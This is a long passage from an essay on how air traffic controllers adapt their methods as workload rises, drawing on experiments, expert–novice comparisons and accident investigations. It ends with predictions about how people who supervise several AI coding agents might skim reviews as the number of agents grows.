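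The harder conflict involved three aircraft and would become a loss of separation after 240 seconds. The paper says in one place that 11 students prevented it and in another that 13 did. Those who succeeded gave an average of 2.2 instructions, and those who failed gave 0.7. Both groups looked at the three aircraft for more than a minute. Those who failed looked slightly longer, but the difference was not significant. Navia and colleagues conclude that students who failed at the easier conflict had mostly not noticed it, while those who failed at the harder one had noticed it but couldn't work out what to do.

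This describes the failures more precisely than a workload rating can, but it doesn't show that heavy traffic caused them. The researchers analysed no such conflicts in the scenarios with six aircraft, so the students might have missed them there too. Both conflicts also began at the same time, so a student who spent the first two minutes puzzling over three aircraft had less time for the other two.

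Even so, eye tracking could help show whether anyone can see a check being dropped. Until the aircraft get too close, the radar screen looks the same whether a student has missed a conflict or has noticed it and is still deciding what to do. The eye tracker can distinguish the two cases, but in this experiment it did so only afterwards, because the researchers had to mark each aircraft's position on the recordings by hand, frame by frame.

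## Comparisons of experienced and novice controllers

Qualified controllers routinely handle conflicts like those students missed in the eye-tracking experiment, and Sperandio found that more experienced controllers switch to economical methods sooner. Comparing experts with novices may show which skills make those methods possible, but it is harder to tell whether controllers learn these skills on the job or whether the people who stay in the job already had them.

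### How experts save later work

Experienced controllers often see several aircraft as one event, while novices see them separately. According to the National Research Council, experienced controllers may recognise a conflict directly instead of focusing on each aircraft involved. They can group aircraft this way even without a shared route, which many structure-based abstractions depend on. This saves work later because a controller checking the conflict again has only one thing to update.

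In *Évaluation d'un système de résolution de conflits, ERASMUS*, a thesis on software for reducing controllers' workload, Paubel (2011) suggests that a single cue, such as a call sign, could bring back everything an expert controller knows about a conflict. He draws on Ericsson and Kintsch's (1995) theory of expert memory, which explains how experts can break off a task for several minutes and resume it without doing worse. He did not test the idea.

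Under heavier load, experts also act earlier on doubtful cases, where the controller can't yet tell whether two aircraft will pass safely. Waiting to find out can mean watching the pair for a long time. Paubel describes a study by Bisseret and Girard (1973) in which experts under heavier load more often made a decisive change at once, which removed the need to find out. One controller told Bisseret about waiting to see how doubtful cases developed, but treating them as conflicts straight away when very busy.

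Suppose, with invented figures, that a controller has six doubtful pairs of aircraft, each due to cross in ten minutes. Looking at each pair for six seconds every minute takes six minutes in total, and some pairs may still need an instruction at the end. Moving one aircraft in each pair to another level takes about 20 seconds, including a check that it has levelled off, or two minutes for all six. This saves about four minutes and adds safety margin, but if only one pair would have come too close, five crews get worse service because they changed level unnecessarily.

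Controllers do less work when they can remember a solution instead of inventing one. The National Research Council explains that they can retrieve a suitable action from memory in familiar situations, but may have to imagine an action's consequences before trying it in unfamiliar ones. They can also prepare for events they expect. For example, a controller who sees aircraft heading for a storm can choose a route around it before the first pilot asks, and then has less to work out when several ask at once.

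Practice may also shorten the reasoning. In ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking that Paubel applies to controllers, someone who repeatedly works through the same four steps eventually goes straight from the first to the last.

### What the comparisons found

*Cognitive Task Analysis of Prioritization in Air Traffic Control* (1992) compared four groups of controllers from all 20 en route centres in the continental United States. The groups ranged from trainees with no formal radar training to expert controllers who had become supervisors. The researchers used seven methods, including interviews, to find out how knowledge and decision-making differed with skill.

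Seamster, Redding and colleagues (1993) studied the expertise of American en route controllers. According to Paubel, they found that novices had more trouble using efficient strategies and therefore managing their workload, which would rise almost in a straight line with task demands. Paubel suggests that novices find it hard to pick out the information that matters.

The experts in Sperandio's 1971 study, by contrast, changed methods as traffic grew. According to Paubel, they stopped considering refinements such as fuel use at four aircraft and turned to standard procedures above eight. Bainbridge put standard routing at eight, so the boundaries are approximate. A novice who can't change methods this way would have to do the full work for every aircraft.

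Paubel reports that Enard (1975) found novices better than experts at estimating the minimum separation between two aircraft. The novices reasoned more precisely but with more effort, while the experts relied more on how the traffic looked and on simple logic. Averty (1998) proposed that experts make a rough judgement almost as soon as an aircraft enters the sector, and that this judgement is too cautious but takes little effort. Experts may therefore predict the distance between two aircraft less accurately than novices but decide more quickly whether to intervene.

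Rantanen and Nunes (2005) found no difference between 13 novices and 14 experts who were shown two aircraft and had to decide as quickly as possible whether they were in conflict. The researchers expected people to compare heights first, then check whether the paths converged, and consider speed only if the answer was still unclear. Response times were longest when people needed all three pieces of information.

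Paubel attributes this to the training, in which participants had to get at least 95% of the answers right before they could continue. Experts therefore could not rely on rough, cautious judgements, which would have produced too many false alarms. He points to a study by Stankovic, Raufaste and Averty (2008) in which controllers only had to judge the risk of conflict, and experts were faster and used different information.

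The task may also have given experts little chance to use their skills. With only two aircraft on the screen, they had no other aircraft to group and no later work to avoid. A comparison of 27 people could also easily miss a moderate difference between experts and novices.

### Skill and years of service

Buckley, O'Connor and Beebe (1969) gave controllers identical traffic problems in a simulated sector of the Los Angeles centre. Mogford and colleagues report that the controllers' skill varied considerably and that the differences widened as traffic grew. This finding challenged the assumption that all qualified controllers perform about equally well.

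Cobb and colleagues looked at age and experience instead. In two studies, they compared these with ratings of qualified radar controllers' work, which in the later study came from supervisors and colleagues:

| | En route controllers (1967) | Approach controllers (1973) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | More than 500 | Several hundred, at 17 busy facilities |
| Age range | 26 to 51 | 27 to 60 |
| Correlation between age and rating | −0.14 to −0.18 | −0.36 to −0.44 |
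| Correlation between experience and rating | Not significant | −0.23 to −0.29 |

Older approach controllers got lower ratings, and so did those with more experience. But in the 1973 study, once the researchers removed the effect of age, experience was almost unrelated to the ratings.

Older controllers have usually been in the job longer, so age can make experience look harmful. In the 1973 study, the midpoints of the correlation ranges are −0.40 for age and −0.26 for experience. If age and experience correlated with each other at 0.65, age alone would produce the full −0.26, because −0.40 × 0.65 = −0.26. A correlation of that size is plausible in a job that most people enter young.

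Buckley measured how much controllers differed from one another, and Cobb measured whether those differences were related to years of service. Their results are compatible because skill can vary widely among people with the same experience.

Cobb's samples also left out the years when experience probably matters most. All the controllers were already qualified, and more than 90% of the 1967 sample had over six years' experience, so we can learn little from them about what novices gain from practice.

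Ratings are also a weak measure of how well someone handles heavy traffic. In the Buckley study, ratings correlated with simulator results, such as conflicts and delays, at only −0.23 to −0.31, so they shared at most about 10% of their variance. Mogford and colleagues add that raters may have been biased against older controllers.

A small difference in skill can be invisible in light traffic and obvious in heavy traffic. Suppose, with invented figures, that one controller needs 60 seconds of work per aircraft and another needs 75. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals, if 20 aircraft arrive in an hour, they wait an average of 30 seconds for the faster controller and 54 seconds for the slower one. With 45 an hour, the average waits are 3 minutes and nearly 19 minutes. A supervisor who watches mostly quiet hours could easily give both controllers the same rating.

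Buckley's result therefore doesn't show that better controllers change their methods in heavy traffic. The gap could widen even if everyone kept to one method, as long as some people carried it out faster. To find out, researchers would need to record what each controller did at each traffic level, as well as the resulting conflicts and delays.

The stronger link between age and ratings at busy approach facilities fits the idea that heavy traffic exposes differences between controllers. But approach control is a different job from en route control, so traffic may not be the reason. Buckley found that older controllers were more cautious and tended to delay traffic more, though the link with delays was weak enough to be chance. Raters who valued speed might have marked older controllers down for giving up service to protect safety.

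### The trainees who left

Experienced controllers could differ from novices even if nobody learned anything, because trainees who can't cope leave. Suppose half of 100 trainees use economical methods and nobody ever changes method. If 10 of those 50 and 30 of the other 50 leave during training, 40 of the 60 who qualify use economical methods, so the share rises from 50% to 67%.

There is some evidence that the people who leave differ from those who stay. Collins, Schroeder and Nye (1991), whose work Mogford and colleagues summarise, measured the anxiety of trainees hired after the 1981 controllers' strike. Trainees with high scores more often failed at the FAA's academy, switched to another type of control work during field training, or left altogether. The trainees as a group were already less anxious than college students or military recruits, so some selection may have happened before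 training began.

Anxiety may also be related to skill. In the Buckley study, the better controllers tended to be relatively free from anxiety and depression, less timid and somewhat non-conformist. The correlations between personality and simulator performance were around 0.50. Training could therefore screen out some of the people who would have done worst in heavy traffic. Neither study shows that anxious people are less able to switch to economical methods.

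Promotion may also have affected who was in each group. The most expert group in the 1992 comparison were supervisors, who may have been promoted because they were unusually good. Promotion could also distort Cobb's results. If the best controllers tend to move into management in their thirties and forties, those still working at the radar at older ages would have lower average ratings even if nobody's skill had declined with age.

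Selection can't easily explain why an expert's skill depends on the place. The National Research Council says that much expertise is specific to a facility or even a sector, so a controller may have to reason through a problem in a new sector that they would solve by routine in a familiar one. A controller who moves keeps the same personality and general ability and lacks only the local knowledge. Enard's result also suggests learning. If training simply kept the people who were best at judging traffic, the experts should have estimated separation better than the novices, but they did not.

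Storms disrupt the standard flows, which allows a similar comparison within the same controller. Controllers report an intense feeling of overload during storms, and Paubel thinks they may be temporarily returning to a novice's way of working. But storms also make the task harder, so the overload doesn't prove that controllers have lost the benefit of experience.

Selection and learning probably both contribute to the differences between experienced and novice controllers. Researchers could separate them by testing a whole class of trainees at entry and retesting those who qualified. The entry scores would show how much those who later left differed from those who stayed, and the change among those who stayed would show how much they had learned. The second test would need new traffic so that they couldn't improve just by remembering the traffic from the first.

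### Checks that experts skip

Experts could also be faster because they leave out checks that protect aircraft. Rough judgements that are too cautious don't seem to remove this protection, because the usual mistake is to move an aircraft that would have been safe anyway, which inconveniences the crew and the airline. But caution helps only while the aircraft do what the controller expects, and not if a pilot later climbs through an assigned height.

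Controllers' recall in heavy traffic gives some reason for concern. Paubel describes an experiment by Bisseret (1970), who interrupted simulations without warning and asked controllers what they could recall. The simulations had three traffic densities, with 35, 56 or 77 pieces of information to deal with. Controllers recalled about three pieces per aircraft at every density, but in heavier traffic they forgot more of the aircraft that weren't in conflict.

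The controllers seem to have forgotten whole aircraft while remembering as much as before about the others. Sperandio's controllers, by contrast, considered fewer facts about each aircraft as traffic grew. Both can be true, since controllers may remember facts they aren't using. A controller can still check a forgotten aircraft, because it is still on the radar screen, but has to remember or notice that it needs checking, and may take longer to work out what it was supposed to do.

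Experience can make unexpected events harder to notice. Controllers, like experts in every field, easily perceive what they expect, and the National Research Council warns that this leaves them vulnerable to the unexpected. It also says that skilled controllers notice subtle cues that something unusual may be about to happen. Experience may therefore help controllers notice trouble that gives some warning, but make it harder to notice trouble that comes without any.

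Comparisons of speed and ratings can't settle this, because a controller who skips a check usually looks faster and gets the same result. A better test would use a conflict the controller has already resolved. Five minutes after the controller moves one of the aircraft to a safe height, that aircraft would start to drift back toward its old one. Researchers would measure how long experts and novices took to notice in light and heavy traffic.

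If experts noticed later than novices at both traffic levels, their economical methods would be removing some protection. I expect novices to notice sooner in light traffic, because they keep rechecking, but later in heavy traffic, because they have no time left to look.

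## Incident and accident reports: when adaptation runs out

Accident investigators can sometimes use radio recordings, radar tracks and the controller's own account to work out, to the second, how long a controller took to notice that an aircraft was in the wrong place. They can also show what else the controller was doing, which matters because a controller can run out of time even with very few aircraft.

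### From planning to reacting

Hollnagel's 1993 model, which links the way people work to the time they have, contains four modes of control:

| Mode | How a controller in this mode would work |
|---|---|
| Strategic | Decides well ahead how to fit the whole flow together, such as which stream of arrivals should land first |
| Tactical | Follows familiar procedures and plans a few steps ahead |
| Opportunistic | Does whatever stands out next, such as answering the latest call |
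| Scrambled | Acts almost at random, repeating instructions or abandoning them halfway |

Controllers usually begin to slip from one mode to the next by planning less far ahead. A controller who normally settles the landing order ten minutes in advance starts settling it when the aircraft are already near the runway, and later just reacts to whoever calls. In her testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), cites research showing that radio calls draw a controller's attention to the aircraft that is talking. This does little harm if the controller can check the other traffic between calls, but when calls come back to back, the order in which pilots call in effect determines the order of the controller's work.

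Once the controller has no easier method left, requests start to queue and waiting times rise steeply. Pilots who get no answer call again, and two who call at once block each other, so the queue adds to the radio traffic. Eventually the controller forgets an aircraft. One told to wait is the easiest to forget, because its crew have no reason to call.

Controllers call this "losing the picture". The nearest technical term for the picture is situation awareness, which the psychologist Mica Endsley defined in 1988 as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A controller can lose one of these and keep the others, for example by knowing where two aircraft are but wrongly expecting them to stay apart.

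### Los Angeles, 1991

On the evening of 1 February 1991, a USAir Boeing 737 landed at Los Angeles on a runway where a small SkyWest commuter aircraft was waiting to take off. The collision killed 34 people. It was dark but clear, with 15 miles of visibility. The times below come from the NTSB's *Runway Collision of USAir Flight 1493, Boeing 737 and Skywest Flight 5569* (1991).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
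| 18:03:38 | The SkyWest crew ask to take off from a point partway along the runway |
| 18:04:11 | The controller starts calling a Wings West crew who need to cross the runway, but they have left her frequency by mistake |
| 18:04:33 | The USAir crew call her and get no answer |
| 18:04:44 | She tells SkyWest to move onto the runway and wait while other traffic crosses farther along |
| 18:05:16 | With Wings West back on the frequency, she clears them to cross and mentions the aircraft holding on the runway |
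| 18:05:29 | The USAir crew call again |
| 18:05:53 | She clears USAir to land on the runway where SkyWest is waiting |
| 18:06:08 | A second Wings West crew report that they are ready for take-off, and she has no flight strip for them |
| 18:06:30 | She is still checking whether the second crew have their departure clearance |
| About 18:07 | The aircraft collide |

SkyWest was waiting only for the first Wings West aircraft to cross the runway. After giving that aircraft permission to cross, the controller should next have cleared SkyWest for take-off as soon as the runway was free. Instead, 37 seconds later, she cleared USAir to land. The NTSB concluded that she had become preoccupied with the lost crew and forgotten SkyWest. It also thought she had mistaken the second Wings West aircraft, the same type as SkyWest's, for SkyWest, and so believed the runway was clear.

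The controller's load came from extra tasks rather than the number of aircraft. She had seven aircraft on her frequency at the time of the collision and described the traffic as "light to moderate". But she was also doing the helicopter controller's job, and she had to find a crew who had changed frequency by mistake and then look for a misfiled strip. Her individual instructions mostly sounded normal, as Bartlett's work on fatigue would suggest. One warning sign was that she called the first Wings West crew by the call sign of an aircraft she had dealt with more than four minutes earlier.

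To reduce the workload of the ground controllers, who direct taxiing aircraft, the tower's managers had stopped them from handling flight strips. This added to the work of the local controller, who is responsible for the runway. She had to find out where each crew wanted to take off and keep track of them from memory. Under the FAA's national standards, the ground controller should have marked each strip with the assigned runway. If the ground controllers had been using strips, they would probably have discovered that one was missing before the second Wings West crew reached the runway.

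The NTSB blamed the accident on both distractions, the lost crew and the missing strip. But the controller cleared USAir to land 15 seconds before the second crew called, so the search for their strip can't explain the clearance. At most, it could have kept her from looking at the runway during the last minute. The ground radar display at her position might have reminded her, but it was out of service.

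The official probable cause was that the tower's managers had not provided adequate backup procedures and the FAA had not supervised them properly. FAA evaluators visited in 1989 and 1990, monitoring control positions for 12 hours on the second visit, and did not notice the missing backup either time. The controllers were following local procedure, so an observer would not have seen anyone skip a required step.

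Controllers still forget aircraft on runways. In June 2026, a false warning light delayed a take-off and a controller forgot which aircraft he had cleared to go, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings (Cooper, 2026, *Two planes nearly collided in Boston after a false alarm*).

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. According to *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*, they were the only aircraft in that upper sector, so the load did not come from the number of aircraft. The controller was working alone while a colleague rested, and at a second workstation he was also bringing a delayed airliner in to land at Friedrichshafen, an airport he couldn't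 reach by telephone.

The Boeing reached 36,000 feet almost six minutes before the collision, and the Tupolev was flying at the same height on a crossing path. Comparing the two heights, which controllers usually do first, would have revealed the danger. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) found that the controller did not notice the conflict in time and told the Tupolev to descend too late to keep the required separation. According to the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the onboard collision-avoidance systems told the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller instead, so both aircraft descended. Thirteen seconds before the collision, the Boeing's crew told Zurich they were descending.

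The late instruction therefore worked against the last safeguard, an extreme case of the late, urgent instructions that Muñoz-de-Escalona and colleagues warn about. The BFU also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory rules about the onboard system, and found that the air traffic company had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested.

None of the economical methods that Sperandio described would have helped much here. A standard route saves hardly any work when there are only two aircraft. Most of the controller's work was on other tasks, which only another person could have taken over. The company had decided that one controller was enough for light night traffic, so nobody was in reserve when a different task came up.

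### Washington, 2025

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Of these cases, this one most clearly shows the effect of rising traffic. One controller was handling both the aeroplanes and the helicopters, although the tower had enough staff on duty to split the jobs between two people. Some controllers there preferred to combine the jobs because it saved coordinating with a colleague, the same trade-off Hopkin described for splitting sectors.

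According to Homendy, the controller had between 7 and 12 aircraft in the last 20 minutes before the collision. About 10 to 15 minutes before it, with five helicopters and five aeroplanes, he felt "a little overwhelmed". He considered asking for someone to take over the helicopters but decided against it when one of them left. He told investigators that he would have asked if two more helicopters had arrived.

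About 90 seconds before the collision he had 12 aircraft, two more than when he had felt overwhelmed. Both extra aircraft were aeroplanes. He had five helicopters, the same number as before, so judged by helicopters alone he had not reached the point at which he would ask for help. By then it was probably too late for help anyway, because a colleague would have needed time to learn where the five helicopters were and where they were going.

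The last two minutes contained 29 radio transmissions, or about one every four seconds. That rate isn't exceptional, as the New York approach frequency in Prinzo and McClellan's recordings was busier than that for a whole hour. But the controller was in contact with only six of his 12 aircraft and had to keep track of the other six without any calls to remind him.

Requests to the controller had begun to queue. He told an Air Force helicopter to stand by and got back to it about half a minute later. An airliner approaching the main runway called at the same moment as that helicopter, and a medical helicopter blocked the airliner's second call. The airliner got through on its third attempt, and the controller was talking to it when the other two aircraft collided.

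But he was still planning ahead for the runways. He cleared a waiting aeroplane for immediate take-off so that it would pass the runway intersection before the jet arrived. In Hollnagel's terms, he was working tactically on the runways while his handling of other traffic was closer to opportunistic, so a single label for his state would miss the difference.

### What the Washington controller saved

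Two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. They said they could see it and asked to keep clear of it visually. He approved, which made the crew responsible for staying clear. This is the responsibility abstraction that Histon and Hansman described. Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that the practice reduced controllers' workload, which gave them a reason to approve it as early as possible. The practice had also worked repeatedly, which made it harder for a busy controller to notice when a pilot was not keeping clear.

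The controller could have told the helicopter to wait until the jet had landed. Army pilots interviewed for the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) said controllers had told them to hold when they met traffic landing on the jet's runway. One had flown the route about 200 times and met such traffic fewer than ten times, and the tower had held him every time he neared its path. But no procedure required controllers to hold helicopters, so they used their own judgement. Coast Guard pilots said they often asked to use visual separation when the tower pointed out traffic.

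Holding would have delayed the helicopter and required another instruction later to release it. Approving visual separation took a couple of words and let the helicopter continue. The controller preserved the service and saved effort on protection, which is the opposite of what Sperandio's theory predicts. He probably didn't think he was reducing protection, because the FAA permits the method and the pilots had told him they could see the jet. A choice like this can reduce the safety margin without the controller deciding to put safety second.

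He also meant to tell the jet's crew about the helicopter, but other tasks came first and he never did. Busy controllers are normally allowed to leave out traffic advisories, but the FAA requires them to tell a jet's crew about another aircraft if the two appear likely to merge on the radar screen without enough vertical separation.

About 20 seconds before the collision, a conflict alert sounded in the tower. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight and told them to pass behind it. The crew didn't hear the words "pass behind that" because someone in the helicopter pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking. Homendy argues that he should have issued safety alerts to both crews, giving each the other aircraft's position and an instruction such as to turn or climb. Asking a question took less mental effort, and he was still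 choosing the easier message when there was almost no time left to correct it.

These savings were hard for others in the tower to see. The assistant controller, whose job was to watch for conflicts, was writing down what the helicopters were doing. The supervisor was listening to the controller over a loudspeaker and looking out of the window. He later said there had been no need to separate the jobs because they had only one helicopter at a time, although there had been five on the frequency. He had been supervising for more than two hours, and the NTSB concluded that this and complacency had probably made him less vigilant. The conflict alert may also have had less effect than intended, since such alerts were common at this tower and sounded the same however serious the danger was.

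The NTSB found that the controller's workload harmed his performance, and that the jobs he was combining should have been separate given the traffic. But it traced the probable cause to the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and failed to review it or act on warnings about collisions. The helicopter crew also reported seeing the jet without positively identifying it. One more controller might have given an earlier warning, but the route would still have been dangerous.

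### LaGuardia, 2026

Late on 22 March 2026, an Air Canada jet landing at LaGuardia in New York hit a fire truck, killing both pilots. AP's *Seconds before LaGuardia crash, controller cleared the fire truck to cross* (2026) reports that a controller had cleared the truck to cross the runway 12 seconds before the jet touched down. Traffic and an extra task may both have contributed. Delays had pushed flights later into the evening, and the tower was also handling an airliner whose crew had reported a strong smell in the cabin.

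According to Newsmax's *Report Flags Staffing Issue in Deadly LaGuardia Collision* (2026), which republishes a Reuters report, 70 flights took off or landed between 10 p.m. and the collision at 11:37, about a third more than the average of 53 for the same period since 2022. Two controllers were working in the tower, and one may have been controlling both the runways and the taxiways. The tower's procedures forbade combining those jobs before midnight, a rule managers introduced after a private jet hit a vehicle there in 1997.

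These early reports cannot show which of the pressures mattered. Homendy said investigators had conflicting information about who was directing ground traffic, and she warned against assuming that the controllers were distracted. The fire truck also had no transponder, which is one reason the airport's warning system did not raise an alarm.

### What the reports leave out

Edwards, whose interviews with Maastricht controllers showed how they compensate for pressure, also analysed a database of incident reports. She found that several human factors tend to occur together and are associated with controllers' performance. In Washington, for example, heavy traffic coincided with darkness, a poor radio connection and a supervisor who had spent a long time at his position. Analysts therefore can't easily separate the effect of workload from the effects of other factors. Incident databases also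 leave out busy hours that passed without an incident.

Observers of ordinary work can record those hours. Homendy cites averages from such observations, in which 15% of threats, such as congested frequencies, led to an error, and 13% of errors reduced the safety margin. If threats reduce the margin only through errors, about 2 in 100 do. Accident reports start from the rare sequences that go further, so they don't show how controllers handled the other 98.

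The Washington controller felt overwhelmed, considered asking for help, and recovered when a helicopter left. Investigators asked him about this only because of the collision several minutes later. If the helicopter in that collision had passed behind the jet, the earlier episode would probably have appeared in no record, and nobody would have counted the missing advisory. Many errors also happen in light traffic, so overload can't explain them all.

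Hindsight also affects how investigators judge ordinary actions. The NTSB criticised the assistant in Washington for writing notes about helicopters instead of watching them, and managers in Los Angeles for removing written records that could have reminded a controller where an aircraft was. Both criticisms may be right, since a note is more useful before a busy period than during one. But if the assistant had stopped writing and then forgotten a helicopter, the NTSB might have criticised her for not taking notes.

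Investigators' estimates of workload can also depend on the outcome. The Los Angeles investigators called the workload normal in one place and the controller's combined duties "abnormally burdensome" in another. The Washington investigators thought the controller had probably felt overwhelmed again in the last two minutes, because traffic had risen above the level that troubled him earlier. That inference is reasonable, but it assumes that more aircraft meant more workload, which a study of adaptation needs to test.

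Readers may simplify the findings further. RFE/RL (2004) began its account of the Überlingen report by saying that investigators had blamed the controller, although it added that he was overworked. The BFU had also named the Tupolev crew's response as an immediate cause and listed failures by the company and regulators. *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) starts with a more detailed timeline from the perspectives of both crews and the controller. This helps guard against hindsight bias because it separates what each person could have known at a given moment from what investigators learned later.

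A timeline still covers only one night. To judge whether the missing advisory in Washington reflected a breakdown or a routine shortcut, investigators would need recordings of the same tower handling about 12 aircraft on uneventful evenings. If controllers usually warned both crews, this controller had probably run short of time. If they usually warned only one, the protection of a second warning was already gone before traffic built up.

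## Predictions for people supervising AI agents, and laboratory tests

A programmer who runs several AI agents at once has to divide attention much as a controller does. Each agent works alone for some minutes, then stops with finished code or a question, and the programmer reads, corrects or approves the result. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who had worked this way. Eight usually ran three agents at once, and developers often started another agent rather than wait.

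If people supervising AI agents adapt as controllers do, they will keep their workload tolerable by giving each agent less attention as they add agents. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the reduction.

### How many agents one person can keep busy

If an agent works for 18 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of review, one person can keep (18 + 6) / 6 = 4 agents busy. While the first agent works, the person has time to review the work of the other three.

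Robot researchers call this number the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined it as:

Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that drives in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Interaction effort is the effort a person puts in to get it moving again, usually approximated by the time this takes. They wanted to compare interfaces, since a better one takes less effort per robot and lets one person run more robots. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used neglect tolerance to study when an operator has enough free time to manage several robots.

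By the same formula, ten agents stay busy only if (18 + *r*) / *r* = 10, so the review time *r* must shrink to 2 minutes.

| Agents kept busy | Review time per output | Outputs reviewed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 minutes | 3.3 |
| 4 | 6 minutes | 10 |
| 7 | 3 minutes | 20 |
| 10 | 2 minutes | 30 |
| 19 | 1 minute | 60 |

The person works for the whole hour in every row, so a record of working time would look the same with four agents as with ten, even though each output gets a third as much review with ten.

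If the agents can wait, the person doesn't have to shorten the reviews. With ten agents and 6-minute reviews, each agent works for 18 minutes, waits for 36 and is reviewed for 6. The person still reviews ten outputs an hour, the same as with four agents. Aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so a controller who sticks to a slow method soon runs out of time. The pressure to review agents faster comes from wanting all ten to be productive, or from an employer who expects it. An agent that acts without waiting for approval is more like an aircraft, because its mistakes take effect whether or not anyone has reviewed its work.

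### Why the real number is lower

The formula works best if interaction time doesn't depend on the number of robots, but it probably does. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood divided interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. Choosing and recalling should take longer when there are more robots. If they took 1.5 minutes of each review, to use invented figures, a 6-minute review would leave 4.5 minutes for examining the work and a 2-minute review would leave 30 seconds. Cutting review time to a third would therefore cut the time spent looking for errors to a ninth.

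Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first tried letting a robot run until it failed or reached its goal, but this overestimated how long people would leave it alone. Users redirected robots early when they saw trouble ahead, and gave shorter tasks to robots they didn't trust. Olsen and Wood had more success measuring the time from one command until the robot stopped making progress or received another.

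People might not ignore an AI agent for its full 18 minutes either. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes waiting for an agent as divided monitoring rather than free time. Krol found that controllers rated watching an aircraft as more work than controlling it. If this carries over to AI agents, monitoring them could be tiring.

The example also assumes that each agent finishes just as the person is free to review it. In a standard queueing model where working and review times vary randomly around averages of 18 and 6 minutes, a person with four agents has nothing to review about 21% of the time. A finished agent still waits 6 minutes on average for review to start, because others have finished at about the same time. The person reviews about eight outputs an hour instead of ten. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argued in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control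 of Multiple UAVs* that estimates of how many drones one operator can control have to include waiting times.

Robotics researchers still use similar arithmetic, with the same caveat. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help one robot needed with four tasks, and estimated that ten robots would take between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time. It warns that these averages don't put an upper limit on how many robots might need help at once or how long each might wait.

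The simple formula also treats the agents' tasks as independent. In a survey before Long and colleagues' experiment, 14 of the 16 participants said they had experienced overlapping or conflicting edits by different agents. Resolving these conflicts adds work beyond reviewing each agent separately.

### Predictions from the controller findings

Each prediction in the table needs a person who supervises different numbers of agents on similar work.

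| As agents multiply, supervisors will | What controllers do | Observable sign | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read less of each output | Consider fewer facts about each aircraft | They open fewer files and spend less time on each output | Reading per output stays the same, and finished work waits longer |
| Approve in batches | Treat a line of aircraft as one stream | Several approvals follow a single look | Each approval still follows its own inspection |
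| Give uniform instructions | Use standard routes and speeds | Instructions to different agents become more alike | Instructions stay as specific to each task as before |
| Drop secondary checks, such as style, tests and documentation | Refuse shortcuts and omit additional services | Comments on style stop while comments on serious errors continue | Checks for serious errors lapse first, or at the same time |
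| Intervene later | Notice conflicts later | More time passes between an agent's first visible mistake and its correction | The delay stays the same |
| Report level workload for a while | Give flat ratings after changing method | Ratings level off while review time per output falls | Ratings rise in step with the number of agents, even though reviews get shorter |
| Fail abruptly | Fall behind once they have no easier method | Missed serious errors stay rare, then jump | Missed errors rise steadily from the second agent onwards |

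Shorter reading times would be weak evidence for the controller theory, because anyone who is already busy all hour must spend less time on each output to get through more of them. Most people probably can't read everything even with a few agents. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of roughly 3,200 words of output for a single request, which would take over 13 minutes to read at an average speed of 238 words a minute. A 6-minute review therefore covers at most 45% of it, and a 2-minute review 15%.

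The order in which supervisors drop checks is a better test of Sperandio's theory, which predicts that people will protect what matters most. Automated tests are a difficult case because, like traffic advisories, they may look optional. The code can work without them, but a supervisor who stops asking for them may unintentionally give up protection against serious errors.

Growing trust could produce some of the same signs without an increase in workload. For example, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that reviewers of agent-written code approved more of it over time while commenting 28% less. A test therefore has to vary the number of agents while holding the supervisors' experience constant. If people supervise one agent in their first week and eight in their tenth, the test can't separate the effects of workload and familiarity.

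### One person and many robots

In early robot research, Olsen and Goodrich predicted that performance would rise as an operator took on more robots, until the operator's attention ran out and another robot would add nothing. Olsen and Wood thought performance might even fall if the surplus robots still demanded attention. Both predictions are less severe than the abrupt failure that the controller findings suggest, probably because the robots in their examples stop and wait at obstacles when neglected, which wastes time but does no damage.

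Olsen and Wood tested their version of the formula with simulated robots at three levels of ability. All the robots had the same interface, so the interaction effort calculated from the formula should have been the same for each type. The formula described many of the results, but the relationships were more complicated than it implied.

One person cannot directly control every robot in a large group, because an operator with 100 robots has only 36 seconds an hour for each. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a programme for teams of up to 250 air and ground robots that combined robots able to act as a swarm with ways for people to generate tactics quickly. *GURU* (2026) reports that in field studies by Adams and colleagues (2023), one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but the person's measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold.

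This result supports the idea that people can handle far more machines by directing them in groups. It fits less well with the prediction that workload stays level. Workload crossed the threshold repeatedly, so it must also have dropped below it between crossings, either because the operators adapted or because the mission became quieter.

Keeping every robot busy may also be the wrong goal. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied teams of operators supervising independent robots, first with people and then with simulated operators. The simulations suggested that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. One possible reason appears in the queueing example, where the same randomness that leaves a person idle 21% of the time also makes finished agents wait. Adding a fifth agent to fill the idle time would make all of them wait longer.

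### What people miss with a single agent

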